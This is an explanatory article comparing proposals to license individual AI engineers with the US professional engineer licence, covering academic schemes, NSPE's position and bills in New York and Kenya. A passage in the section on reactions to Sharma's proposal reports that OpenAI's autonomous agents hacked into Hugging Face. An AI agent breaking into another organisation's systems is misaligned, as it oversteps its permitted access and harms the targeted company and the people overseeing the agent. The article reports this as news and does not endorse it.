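# Proposals to license individual AI and machine learning engineers

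## What a personal licence is and how engineers get one

A personal licence is legal permission for a named individual to do work that is illegal without it. Physicians in the United States need one, and so do many of the structural engineers who design bridges and public buildings. Machine learning engineers can train a model and help release it to millions of users without a licence, a professional examination or oversight by a professional body.

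Some scholars and engineering bodies want to change that, at least for AI whose failure could seriously harm people. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma has proposed her own scheme, and a bill has gone before the New York legislature. These ideas are easier to judge by comparison with an existing licence. The engineering licence is the obvious choice because engineers, like AI developers, mostly work in teams, often as employees, on designs too large for one person.

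### The route to a PE licence

Each US state and territory licenses engineers through its own board, and there is no national licence. A person who wants to practise in two states needs a licence from both, though the second board can usually license someone already licensed elsewhere without making them retake the main examinations. A licence holder is called a professional engineer, or PE.

The boards coordinate through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which had 69 member boards in August 2025, according to its *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025). NCEES writes the national examinations and publishes a template statute, the *Model Law* (2023), for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Only the state's own law binds an engineer, so the details vary, but the main steps are much the same everywhere.

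The *Model Law* first requires a candidate to have an engineering degree, either from a programme accredited by ABET, which reviews US engineering courses, or one that meets NCEES's own education standard. The candidate then takes the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) examination, usually around the end of the degree. A graduate who passes can become an "engineer intern", a status that gives no right to practise as a professional engineer.

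The applicant then needs four years of "progressive" engineering experience, meaning work of a grade and character that suggests to the board that the person may be competent to practise. A master's degree reduces this to three years. Applicants with a doctorate need only two years if they have passed the FE examination, or they may skip that examination and complete all four years. The second test is the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) examination, which, according to NCEES's *Exams*, tests for a minimum level of competency in a particular engineering discipline. A licence is therefore evidence that its holder has met a minimum standard and does not rank engineers by talent. The applicant must also supply five references and be of good character and reputation.

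NSPE describes the required experience as four qualifying years, typically under a professional engineer. Boards can also consider experience under an unlicensed supervisor if they receive the supervisor's credentials. At the August 2025 meeting, a committee proposed changes that would have removed the sentence allowing this, but delegates voted to restore it. An AI engineering profession would start with no licensed senior engineers, so it would depend heavily on a provision like this.

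States also differ on the order of the steps. Under the *Model Law*, a candidate meets the other requirements before taking the examinations. In Florida, a graduate who has passed the FE examination can take the PE examination without any engineering experience. However, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE) cites NCEES statistics showing that first-time candidates are more likely to pass if they have at least four years of experience.

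Texas is a useful example, partly because its statute deals expressly with software. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (TBPELS) starts from the same accredited degree and FE examination. Under section 1001.302 of the Texas Occupations Code (2019), a graduate of an approved engineering curriculum needs at least four years of active practice. Texas is less strict than the template about education, because TBPELS can also license people with unaccredited engineering degrees or degrees in related sciences. For boards that admit such applicants, NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) recommends six years of experience for someone with an accredited degree in engineering technology, eight for a degree in a related science such as physics or mathematics, and twenty for someone with no degree. Texas also has its own examination on professional conduct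 and ethics. It does not license by discipline, so every Texas PE holds the same licence. TBPELS (2025) tells applicants that each PE has a duty not to practise outside their own competence.

The licence expires on a fixed date. Under the *Model Law*, the holder renews it by paying a fee and meeting the board's requirements for continuing professional competency, which in practice means continuing education. Texas is moving to a two-year renewal cycle, so its board, TBPELS, will renew licences that expire on 31 December 2026 for 25 months, to January 2029.

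NCEES (2026) recorded about 50,500 FE examinations and 26,000 PE examinations in the first three quarters of its 2025–26 fiscal year. The FE figure for the same period two years earlier was about 41,300. Roughly half as many people take the PE as the FE, though retakes make the comparison imprecise. Many engineers never get a licence because their jobs do not require one.

### Boards, seals and responsible charge

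A licensing board is the public body that admits people to a profession, sets its rules and disciplines its members. In Texas, under TBPELS's *Acts and Rules* (2026), the governor appoints nine voting members with the consent of the state senate: five engineers, one land surveyor and three members of the public. Engineers hold a majority on the board that regulates them, and fees from the people it regulates pay for its work.

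Responsible charge is direct control and personal supervision of engineering work by the licensed engineer who answers for it. The *Model Law* allows unlicensed employees to do engineering work if they make no final design decisions and a licensed engineer supervises and verifies their work. This lets one licence cover a whole team, so licensing AI work would not have to mean licensing every programmer.

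A licensed engineer takes responsibility for a design document by adding a seal, which consists of a stamp and signature and carries the engineer's name, licence number and state. Sealing plans that the engineer neither prepared nor had responsible charge of is an offence, and the board can suspend or revoke the licence for it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (TBPELS) has warned of a significant rise in reports of drawings with fraudulent seals, sold through freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr and Upwork.

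In many US states, the industrial exemption lets a company's employees do engineering on its own products or facilities without a licence. The Texas version covers the research, development, design and production of a company's products, which by statute include computer software, hardware and semiconductor devices. It applies only to people who do not offer engineering services to the public. An employee who builds a Texas company's own AI model would ordinarily need no engineering licence, even if the work counted as engineering. Section 1001.301 of the Texas Occupations Code also lets such employees use the word "engineer" in some settings, although the state otherwise reserves that title for licence holders.

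The exemption has a limit that AI proposals could use. The same section of Texas law lets the board require, by rule, that a licensed engineer design and seal certain manufactured products used by the public, where public safety makes this necessary. It is arguable whether that power covers software, since the legislature mentioned software when defining a slightly different phrase. Although many legislatures have enacted industrial exemptions, NCEES includes no general one for individuals in its *Model Law*, and its manual urges every qualified person who practises engineering to seek a licence, even if exempt.

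In 2025, NCEES also adopted a position on the use of AI by licensed engineers and surveyors. They keep ultimate responsibility for their decisions and must check the output independently before relying on it. A structural engineer who uses a model to size a beam, for example, is still responsible for the beam. The position places no duty on the people who trained the model and is not a step towards licensing AI developers.

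### Licensing persons, firms and models

"Licensing AI" can mean several different things. The example of a company that sells a model for spotting strokes on brain scans helps to distinguish them.

Under a personal licensing law, only licensed individuals could do certain work, such as approving a model's design, and they could lose the right to do it. A certification, such as a machine learning certificate from a cloud provider, is weaker. An employer might value it, but the law would let an engineer without one do the same job. NCEES accepts certification on those terms but opposes it when it is meant to replace a legal licence.

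Title protection restricts who can use a job title, but not who can do the work. If a state protected the title "AI engineer", an unlicensed member of the team could keep building the stroke model and call herself a developer. Texas engineering law restricts both the title and, outside its exemptions, the work.

A firm licence would allow a company to sell medical AI. Model approval would cover a particular model, such as one for stroke, and the company would need it before training or releasing that model. A substantially different model would need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already applies product approval of this kind to drugs and medical devices.

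These tools can work together, and in engineering they often do. Under the *Model Law*, a firm that offers engineering services to others needs a certificate of authorization, which is a firm licence. To get one, it must name a licensed engineer as its managing agent, responsible for the firm's engineering work in that state. The certificate relieves neither the firm nor the individual engineer of responsibility. Two features of this arrangement would matter for any AI version of it. First, a firm that does engineering only for itself, its parent or its subsidiary needs no certificate. Second, NCEES opposes any requirement that a firm's officers or owners hold licences, provided that licensed people are in responsible charge, so the executive who decides what to sell and when can be someone with no licence for the board to suspend or revoke.

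Most of the AI licensing that researchers and politicians have debated since 2023 would apply to firms or models. An early and influential example is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The paper discusses licensing the deployment, and potentially the development, of frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It also covers other options, including a supervisory authority with power to identify and punish developers who break safety standards, and warns of the risks of both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

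In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that called for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with this body. The licence would cover the company's activity, and its employees would not need their own.

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed plan for model approval, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A firm would need the regulator's authorization before training a model with more than some large amount of computation. During training, the regulator and the firm would draw up a list of requirements for release, with experiments to test each one. The firm could release the model only after the experiments showed that it met the requirements, and then only under stated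 conditions. The plan's weak points are technical. For example, people may be unable to write a complete list of requirements or devise a reliable experiment for each. Licensing the staff would not solve either problem, although it might change who has to admit that a test is inadequate.

Drugs are the other common comparison. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for drug-style approval of AI. *Certified Safe* traces the American history of drug approval to 1937, when a company chemist named Harold Watkins developed a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling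 it. This requirement applied to the drug and its manufacturer, and it would have worked whatever qualifications Watkins held.

The newest arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is weaker than any of these. It is a set of voluntary commitments on AI, which the Trump administration calls "Super Intelligence", that the president and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The accord does not license the companies, and the people on their safety teams do not need any state's permission to work there.

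All of these schemes could make AI safer without identifying an individual who is professionally accountable. A regulator can fine a company or keep a model off the market while the engineers who judged it ready remain unknown outside the company. The stated purposes of the Texas statute that licenses engineers are to protect the public, show people who may practise, and "fix responsibility for work done". A personal licence for AI would share that last purpose and so raise the question of which named person is responsible for the work, which a company permit or a model test can leave open.

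## The proposals to license AI engineers

At least five published proposals would license the people who build AI, so that named individuals answer for it. They come from a researcher at Oxford, two groups of academics, a law professor and a society of licensed engineers. They disagree mainly over how many people would need a licence. One covers every developer of medium- or high-risk AI, while another covers only the person who signs off a system. Lawmakers in New York and Kenya have also received bills on AI licensing, although neither would give engineers anything like the Professional Engineer (PE) licence.

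### From ethics codes to licences

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics. Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and the law requires them to pursue it. They also have long-established norms and boards that can bar them from practising. AI developers had no equivalent. A computing society could expel a member for breaking its code of ethics, but in most countries the member could keep working because the work needed no licence.

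Mittelstadt also asked whether codes change behaviour. He cited a study in which the code of the ACM, a large computing society, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis that found no discernible effect from merely having a code. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This is good evidence against relying on voluntary principles, but weaker evidence for a licence, because an employer or a regulator can also enforce a code.

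His recommendation on licensing takes up one cautious paragraph. He thought it "may be necessary" to make AI development a formal profession, beginning with developers of elevated-risk or public sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He considered it inconsistent to license doctors and lawyers but let anyone build the systems that assist or replace their judgement. He did not propose an examination, a board or a list of penalties, and he thought stronger professional accountability unlikely in the near term, partly because earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress. He next recommended paying more attention to the organisations that employ developers.

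In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021), Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai went much further, proposing that AI development become a single profession modelled on medicine, with a mandatory licence for every developer of medium- to high-risk systems. Rules such as the AI regulation that the European Union was then considering would determine each system's risk level. National organisations would keep registers of AI developers and maintain a professional code, and developers who behaved unethically could lose their licences.

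Their main aim is to protect developers who refuse unethical work. They report that developers often approached them at conferences to ask whether they should risk their jobs over products they thought discriminatory. Existing ethics guidelines gave these developers nothing to rely on when a manager disagreed. A licensed developer could point to a code of ethics that would also bind any likely replacement.

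This protection is also why Strümke and colleagues insist on one profession. If several bodies published competing codes, developers and the public would not know which one applied, and large companies could sponsor whichever suited them. But a single profession needs a definition of an AI developer, and many people who build AI already belong to other professions or to none. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that society must overcome it, but they do not offer a definition.

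They also admit that professional codes may have less effect than they believe. Their history of medicine is mixed evidence, because some of the most important medical codes followed abuses by medical professionals, including those in Germany and Japan during the Second World War. The medical profession may have learned from these abuses, but its recognised status did not prevent them.

### Licensing the person who signs

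Licensing every developer would be a huge undertaking. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023), by the University College Dublin computer scientists NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, proposes a smaller profession. A licensed "AI Architect", a title protected by law, would have to sign certain AI systems, while other programmers could work without a licence. This is similar to responsible charge in engineering, where one licensed engineer can take responsibility for a team's work.

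A statute would create a regulatory body to set the educational requirements and decide which tasks to reserve for Architects. In the paper's diagram of a machine learning project, the Architect appears at several stages of development and deployment, not only at final approval. Architects would make sure someone had properly checked the datasets and would oversee any substantial change to the system or to the setting in which people use it.

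NiFhaolain and colleagues focus on individuals because a corporation exists partly to shield people from personal liability. Someone harmed by an Architect's negligence could sue the Architect, whose professional indemnity insurance would pay a successful claim. In return, the law would protect Architects from dismissal for carrying out their professional duties. The company would also remain responsible.

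NiFhaolain and colleagues' evidence includes a survey of Irish law. The European Commission's database listed 229 regulated professions in Ireland, of which 69 required indemnity insurance. The insured professions ranged from surgeons to estate agents, and all could damage people's health, safety or rights. NiFhaolain and colleagues argue that AI developers can do the same kinds of damage and that the law should treat some of them similarly. The survey cannot show that regulation made any of these professions safer. The paper suggests testing this for AI by comparing projects that led to human rights breaches with projects in which an Architect had defined tasks.

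The paper's proposal also has the most practical starting point of the five. A government would first require an Architect for every AI system it bought, which would give companies a reason to employ Architects. Other sectors could follow in stages.

NiFhaolain and colleagues also want the Architect to answer personally for the accuracy of explanations of AI decisions, whatever the employer would prefer to tell the customer. A bank, for example, might give a rejected borrower a misleading account of why its model refused the loan.

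The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) would build on the existing engineering licence. Its position on public-safety AI lists energy, water, health care, transportation and infrastructure among the critical areas. NSPE also wants upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the original launch, which is demanding for AI because companies often change a model after releasing it.

NSPE's position is vague about who needs the licence. Its opening sentence covers people who deploy AI, but the paragraph on licensure omits them and adds consultants. That paragraph also asks "other technical professionals" to meet the same professional and ethical standards, but doesn't make clear whether they would need licences. NSPE does not propose a new board or examination. A legislature would have to decide whether the current PE examinations are a sensible test for someone who trains neural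 networks.

The National Society of Professional Engineers represents licensed engineers, so its profession would grow if lawmakers took its advice. But the approach has an advantage, because every state already has a board that can issue licences and hear complaints.

### Sharma's case for a licensed profession

Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches at Fordham University, has proposed the most developed scheme. *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) outlines it on the legal website Lawfare, and *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) presents it in full in the *Washington University Law Review*.

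Sharma begins by claiming that harm starts in engineering decisions. Her first example is the rush to build AI for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and some hospitals used them on patients. She cites a review of 731 systems, which found that only five had performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Another review found none of the 62 models it examined fit for clinical use, for reasons including bad datasets and basic mistakes in training or testing.

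Sharma separates technical errors from ethical ones. Using house prices from Seattle to train a valuation model for Oaxaca, Mexico, is a technical error, while training a chatbot on 8chan, a message board notorious for bigotry, is an ethical one. Users often cannot see either kind of error, and developers may struggle to correct it after training the model. She therefore wants the law to apply while engineers are still making these decisions.

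The COVID-19 example supports her claim about competence, but it is less clear that engineers were always the right people to hold responsible. Somebody also decided to sell unfinished tools to desperate hospitals, and that person may not have been an engineer.

Another argument for licensing is that the market will not correct the problem, because companies gain from releasing products quickly and customers cannot inspect a model well enough to choose a safer one. Sharma argues that after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, competitors released technology they had held back as too risky.

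She then argues that regulators lack the expertise to make up for this. Governments cannot match AI salaries. In 2011 about half as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into academia, but by 2021 more than twice as many chose industry. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. For example, the European Union and the United States adopted computing power thresholds to decide which models their rules cover. At the time, she writes, no widely available model met them, although many models were already causing harm. Large companies can also influence the officials who write the rules.

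The last alternative she considers is the courts, which she thinks rarely hold developers responsible. Criminal cases usually require proof of intent. In a civil case, the victim must show a concrete injury and prove what caused it, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain how the model works. Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, may also block some claims.

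Sharma concludes that the law should put a duty on the engineer, who understands the system and makes the decisions that shape it. She would keep other regulation and lawsuits, which she thinks will work better if licensed professionals have already set standards and kept records of their decisions.

The weaknesses of regulators and courts do not by themselves show that licensing would work. Her scheme needs Congress to create and fund a federal board, and it needs courts to hear malpractice claims. Her answer on expertise is reasonable, because practising engineers would help write the standards. She also points out that a disciplinary tribunal could hear complaints that a court would have to reject. To limit industry influence, she would add members of the public to the board and suggests having as many non-practising AI engineers as practising ones. This answer is weaker, because many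 of the engineers best qualified to write the rules would work for the companies she fears will influence government.

Under the 2025 scheme, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. Academic research and open-source development would be exempt, just as laboratory medical research does not count as practising medicine. Her own account of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, shows the difficulty with this exemption. She writes that its founder had no real AI engineering talent and built the product from open-source code and research papers. He would have needed a licence, but the people who published the code would not.

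The board would decide what counts as AI engineering, set technical and ethical standards, and could discipline people who broke them. Universities would teach safety and ethics as part of accredited degrees. Engineers could also face malpractice claims, and courts would judge their work by the profession's accepted practices.

Sharma's model for the standards is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which psychiatrists use for diagnosis. She praises the process behind it, in which thousands of experts worked for six years. That timescale is awkward for her argument, because she also criticises government for being slow. ChatGPT did not exist six years ago, so an AI profession would have to write its first standards much faster, and probably with less evidence.

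According to Sharma, the law professor Bryan Choi has considered treating ordinary software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, but is sceptical about doing so for AI engineers because their field is new and lacks agreed standards. Sharma sees this lack of standards as a reason to organise the profession, since licensing would push engineers to agree on them. She is probably right that they could agree on a minimum, such as checking that training data match the intended use. It is much harder to see how a board could fairly judge a choice made in a frontier model when leading experts disagree about it.

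### Reactions to her proposal

In March 2024, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the abstract of a draft of the article in a blog post, *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024). He had "mixed feelings" about the proposal. He could see the appeal, but licensing software engineers had never seemed feasible to him, and he was unsure whether licensing AI engineers was feasible now. His long experience in the field gives his doubt some weight, but the post offers no specific argument for Sharma to answer.

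In a 2024 interview for Fordham University, Sharma said critics most often told her that the field was too young for standards, that licences would slow innovation and that licensing boards tend to restrict competition. They also doubted that engineers with libertarian views would accept licensing.

She replied that discovery differs from commercialisation. Researchers could keep experimenting under her scheme, and she would be content if fewer bad products reached the market. When discussing resistance from engineers, she pointed out that American doctors had once lobbied against licensing but changed their minds when patients began suing them in large numbers. If AI follows the same course, engineers may ask for licences after a wave of lawsuits, but this prediction rests on one profession's history.

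In September 2024 David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, mentioned the proposal at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He was one of several former technology employees who testified about the industry's failure to regulate itself. Harris was not entirely independent of the paper, since Sharma thanks him and Schneier in it for their advice.

By October 2026, rogue AI was in the news. Chris Gosier (2026) reported in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* that OpenAI's autonomous agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face over the summer. Sharma's article had mentioned rogue AI as a long-term possibility, and she told Gosier she had not expected it so soon. She still wanted AI engineering to become a licensed profession, partly so that engineers could object to an order without having to resign.

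However, she said that getting there was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". Engineers first need ways to meet, share information and improve their skills, because that is how professions develop. In 2023 she had proposed starting with legislation, in which Congress or the states would require licences and create a licensing body made up of AI engineers. Her 2025 article already described a slower path, in which degrees and professional associations usually come before mandatory licences. The later remark matters for anyone drafting a bill, because it shows that the leading advocate of licensing AI engineers thinks a statute alone would not create the profession she wants.

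### New York's licensing bill

The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), or A3356, would license the operators of high-risk AI systems. Its main rule, in section 511, is that no person may operate such a system in the state without a licence. The bill counts a corporation as a "person", and the operator is whoever distributes the system and controls its development. If the source code is publicly available, the operator is the platform that hosts it. A company selling a model that detects strokes on brain scans would therefore need a licence, but the engineers who built the model ordinarily would not.

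The bill defines high-risk AI broadly, including systems that influence medical treatment, control vehicles or score people's credit. It also includes AI that assists decisions in any government agency or stores patient records, so a hospital database with a few AI features might qualify.

The applicant would have to describe the system's known uses and name the company's officers and the members of its ethics and risk management board. The board must have at least five people, none of them officers or directors of the company. A company would need a supplemental licence for every additional high-risk system. It would also need the state's consent before changing how a released system makes decisions, though the change would normally count as approved if the state did not respond within 30 business days. These rules combine the licensing of companies with the approval of individual models.

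Section 510 of the bill is badly drafted because it leaves unclear whether individual engineers must apply for a licence. It requires any person who develops a high-risk system "in whole or in part" in New York to apply once the system is in use. Read literally, this could include an employee who wrote a single component. The rest of the bill suggests that the applicant is a business, because the fee depends on the size of the business and the form asks for its officers. Autonomous weapons are the only systems that need a licence at the development stage, and the bill separately bans most of those that lack meaningful human control.

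Applicants would not need a degree or have to pass an examination. The secretary of state, who would issue the licences, could refuse one because of the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of anyone associated with the applicant, so one engineer's record could prevent a company from getting a licence. The secretary could also bar people from future licences if they had helped to develop a system that its creators deliberately failed to register. Some criminal penalties would also apply to employees. For example, an employee who deliberately let high-risk source code spread beyond anyone's control would commit a felony.

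The ethics code in section 529 binds everyone who develops or operates a high-risk system, including people without a licence. Most of its nine principles describe the system, which should be safe, fair and respectful of human autonomy, and they give engineers little guidance on what to do. The bill's general penalty clause applies to anyone who violates the bill, and the maximum penalty is the amount gained from the violation or the damage it caused, whichever is greater. An engineer who has never held a licence might therefore owe a large sum for violating the code.

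This is almost the reverse of what Strümke and colleagues wanted. Engineers would have professional duties but no profession to write those duties or help them resist an employer. The New York Department of State would run the scheme, with non-binding advice from a council of the secretary of state, eleven other state officials and four industry members.

Assembly members Vanel, Blumencranz and Hyndman introduced the New York State Assembly bill on 27 January 2025, and it went to the Committee on Science and Technology the same day. The published text records no later step. The bill belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if the legislature has not passed it by the end of 2026.

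### Kenya's two versions

Kenya's bill is more confusing because two versions give different impressions of it. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (February 2024) reported that AI and robotics businesses would have to register with the Robotics Society of Kenya. Businesses operating without a licence could face a fine of up to one million Kenyan shillings, up to two years in prison, or both. The article quoted a clause allowing the society to grant licences.

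Local reaction was hostile. AI Kenya, which promotes data science in the country, called the bill a severe threat to innovation. Elizabeth Mutua, a university lecturer, thought it would create new offices and taxes without properly regulating AI. TechCabal compared the bill to an earlier one that would have required information technology workers to have degrees, pass examinations and hold individual licences. Parliament passed the earlier bill in June 2022, but President Uhuru Kenyatta refused to sign it after complaints from the industry.

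*The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023), a draft that the Robotics Society of Kenya has circulated, contains neither the licence clause that TechCabal quoted nor any penalty for working without a licence. It offers every Kenyan free individual membership of a new national AI society, which would write a code of conduct for its members. Ordinary members need no degree, and there is no examination. Only the six office bearers, such as the chairperson and treasurer, need a relevant degree and three years of management experience.

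Much of this draft promotes technology. Its aims include data centres in every county, school chess clubs and a universal basic income. Its rules for AI systems include a ban on facial recognition in public spaces and strict requirements for other high-risk AI. These rules do not depend on an engineer's qualifications.

TechCabal most likely reported an earlier version of the circulated draft, and the society later removed the licence, perhaps because of the criticism. The circulated draft is dated 4 September 2023 but refers to a Kenyan cybercrime bill of 2025, so someone must have revised it after TechCabal's article appeared. Its list of the society's functions also jumps from (c) to (g), which is consistent with someone having deleted clauses. Even the earlier version, as TechCabal described it, was aimed at unregistered businesses and would not have tested individual engineers.

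TechCabal reported that lawmakers received the proposal in November 2023. *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* had not become law when the society revised it in 2025 or later, since the revised text is still a bill.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who or what needs a licence | Who would run it | Main requirements | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelstadt | Developers, starting with elevated-risk or public-sector AI | Not specified | Formal professional status; no details of entry | Academic recommendation, 2019 |
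| Strümke and colleagues | All developers of medium- to high-risk AI | National professional organisations | Registration and a binding professional code | Academic proposal, 2021 |
| NiFhaolain and colleagues | The AI Architect who signs off certain systems | A regulatory body created by statute | Qualifications, personal liability and insurance | Academic proposal, 2023 |
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | A federal board with public members | Accredited education, professional standards and malpractice liability | Academic proposal, 2025 |
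| NSPE | People whose AI work directly affects public safety | Not specified | The same licensure standards as professional engineers | Position statement |
| New York State Assembly bill A3356 | Operators of high-risk systems, usually companies | New York Department of State | Licences for systems, outside ethics boards and approval of changes; the ethics code also binds developers | Sent to committee in January 2025; no later step in the published text |
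| Kenyan bill as described by TechCabal | AI and robotics businesses | Robotics Society of Kenya | Registration, with fines or prison for unlicensed businesses | Reportedly before parliament in November 2023 |
| Kenyan bill as later circulated | Nobody | A new national AI society | Free, open membership and a code of conduct | Still a draft in 2025 or later |

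## Who would need a licence and how they would qualify

Any licensing law must define which work requires a licence. Sharma would require one only for commercial practice, which leaves out laboratory research and open-source work, because licences have traditionally applied to people who offer the public an expert product or service. NSPE (2023) adopted direct impact on public safety as the test, and its current position has no exception for research or free software.

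Both rules are harder to apply than they look. For example, three people might contribute to the same medical tool: a researcher who trains the underlying model, an engineer who prepares its data, and a developer at another company who turns the model into a product for doctors.

### Three people who build AI

The researcher works on pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a language model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text. Training models is the only activity that Sharma is certain counts as AI engineering. However, she exempts engineers who explore the limits of the technology in research labs, which also fairly describes this job. The company may not know until training ends whether the work will lead to a product, lead to a published paper or fail.

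A company could exploit this uncertainty by describing all its training as research and putting a licensed engineer in charge only when it decided to sell. The exemption would then cover training, the stage Sharma most wants the law to reach, since she argues that mistakes made there are hard to undo later. A legislature could prevent this by banning the sale of any model unless a licensed engineer had been in charge of its training from the start.

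Under NSPE's rule, the dispute would be over what counts as a "direct" effect. A general-purpose model can affect public safety, but usually only after somebody has connected it to a hospital, a vehicle or a power station, so the researcher's employer could plausibly claim that the effect of pre-training is indirect.

Sharma would let the licensing board decide whether compiling training data or testing a model counts as AI engineering. Excluding data work would be odd, because her own example of a clearly wrong choice is using data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz. But a rule that covered everyone who handles data would go too far. Bryan Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, describes much of this work as mechanical, and notes that companies often give it to low-skilled workers or reuse datasets that others have compiled. Some parts need more judgement, such as designing the set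 of labels that workers will attach to images.

One solution would be to license the person who makes those choices and let the others work under supervision, as engineering already allows under the rules on responsible charge. Sharma also suggests the profession could develop several tiers of licence, much as nurse practitioners now do some work once reserved for physicians. Under NSPE's rule, the need for a licence would depend on what the data was used for. Someone who prepared brain scans for a stroke detector would need one, but someone who prepared film reviews in the same way would not. But an engineer who collects text for a general-purpose model can't know in advance how people will use the model.

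Both rules apply most clearly to the developer of the medical tool, because she sells a product and health care is one of the critical areas NSPE lists. Yet she may never train a model. She might write instructions for one she rents from another company, adjust its settings and connect it to patient records. Sharma thinks model configuration is probably AI engineering, so she would need a licence even though she cannot inspect the training data or repair the model herself. The researcher and the data engineer, who have more control over the model, might not need one.

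There are still good reasons to license the developer, who decides whether to test the tool on patients like those it will serve. Choi points out that a medical system trained in a well-resourced hospital may not suit a poorly resourced one. But a law that licensed only the developer would not cover important decisions made earlier at another company.

NiFhaolain and colleagues would avoid much of this difficulty by licensing only the AI Architect who signs off a system. Nobody would have to decide whether a data engineer counts as an AI engineer. The law would still have to specify which systems need a signature, and whether the medical tool and its underlying model each need one.

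### Education and experience

The proposals contain much less detail about how a person would qualify. NSPE would copy the PE standards, while the academic proposals leave most of the requirements to a future professional body.

| Step | Sharma | NSPE | Strümke and colleagues | NiFhaolain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Accredited degrees with compulsory safety, security and ethics courses | As for a PE | No degree specified; a professional code would replace formal ethics training | Left to a future regulator |
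| Supervised experience | No number of years | As for a PE | Blank | Blank |
| Examination | A rigorous test of skill, with no design | As for a PE, with no AI syllabus | Blank | Blank |
| People already in the field | Blank | Blank | Blank | Gradual introduction, but no rule for admitting them |
| Renewal | Blank | Continuing education, with no hours or interval | Credential maintenance programmes mentioned as a parallel, but no renewal rule | A duty to stay up to date, but no renewal rule |

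Sharma describes the education step in the most detail. Many leading universities already offer AI degrees with similar courses, which she takes as a sign that a standard curriculum is forming. Very few of these degrees require students to study safety, security or ethics, and she would make these subjects compulsory.

Strümke and colleagues disagree with Sharma about ethics training. They argue that once AI developers have a professional code, those who understand and follow it would not need individual training in the methods of ethics, as they believe is the case in medicine. Sharma's requirement is easier for a board to check, because a course appears on a transcript, but taking a course is weak evidence of how someone will behave at work. Her case for a compulsory security course is stronger, because security is partly a technical skill that an examiner can test.

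A degree requirement would make it harder for people who entered AI from other fields or taught themselves to qualify. NSPE was more flexible about this in 2021. In a letter to NIST, the US standards agency, NSPE (2021) recommended that the agency's framework for managing AI risk include a licensed professional engineer or someone qualified by education, examination and experience through a reputable professional or industry organisation. The letter did not propose a licence for AI engineers, but its wording would have recognised a suitable certificate from a computing society, whereas in 2023 NSPE called for the standards of PE licensure.

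Only NSPE's approach implies a specific amount of experience, the four years that engineers usually need. Candidates would have difficulty completing those years because they would lack licensed senior engineers to supervise them, and there may soon be fewer junior jobs as well.

Jonathan Bellack argued in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (October 2026) that AI coding is removing the work through which software engineers learn their trade. New graduates have traditionally started with low-risk tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding minor features, and moved on to larger projects as they proved themselves. AI can now do much of this work. The head of engineering at a small company told Bellack that he could easily cut his team from ten people to three or four. Bellack worries that if companies stop hiring beginners, they will eventually have no experienced engineers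 either.

Bellack thinks architects have a better model of training, in which they learn to design buildings without first working as builders. Junior architects start with analysis and visualisation that draw on their degrees, and licensed architects review their work and gradually introduce them to detailed plans. He expects software engineers to train in a similar way, learning to design systems, write specifications for AI coding agents and check the results without spending years writing code by hand. He also thinks a beginner can now do far more damage with a group of agents than by fixing a few bugs.

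Bellack relies heavily on conversations with the head of engineering and a friend who co-leads an architecture practice. He also mentions almost 200,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of those workers were beginners or how many lost their jobs because of AI. His account of how training could work is more convincing than his evidence about the job market.

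Companies would also need a reason to pay for this kind of training, since by Bellack's own account junior architects cost their firms more than they earn in the early years. Architecture firms have a reason because they need licensed people to stamp plans. Software companies have no comparable reason unless the law creates one, so a licence might have to come before the training. The board would also have to decide whether supervising coding agents counts as engineering experience. Bellack's argument implies that it should, provided that a senior engineer reviews the work closely.

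### How a licensing examination is built

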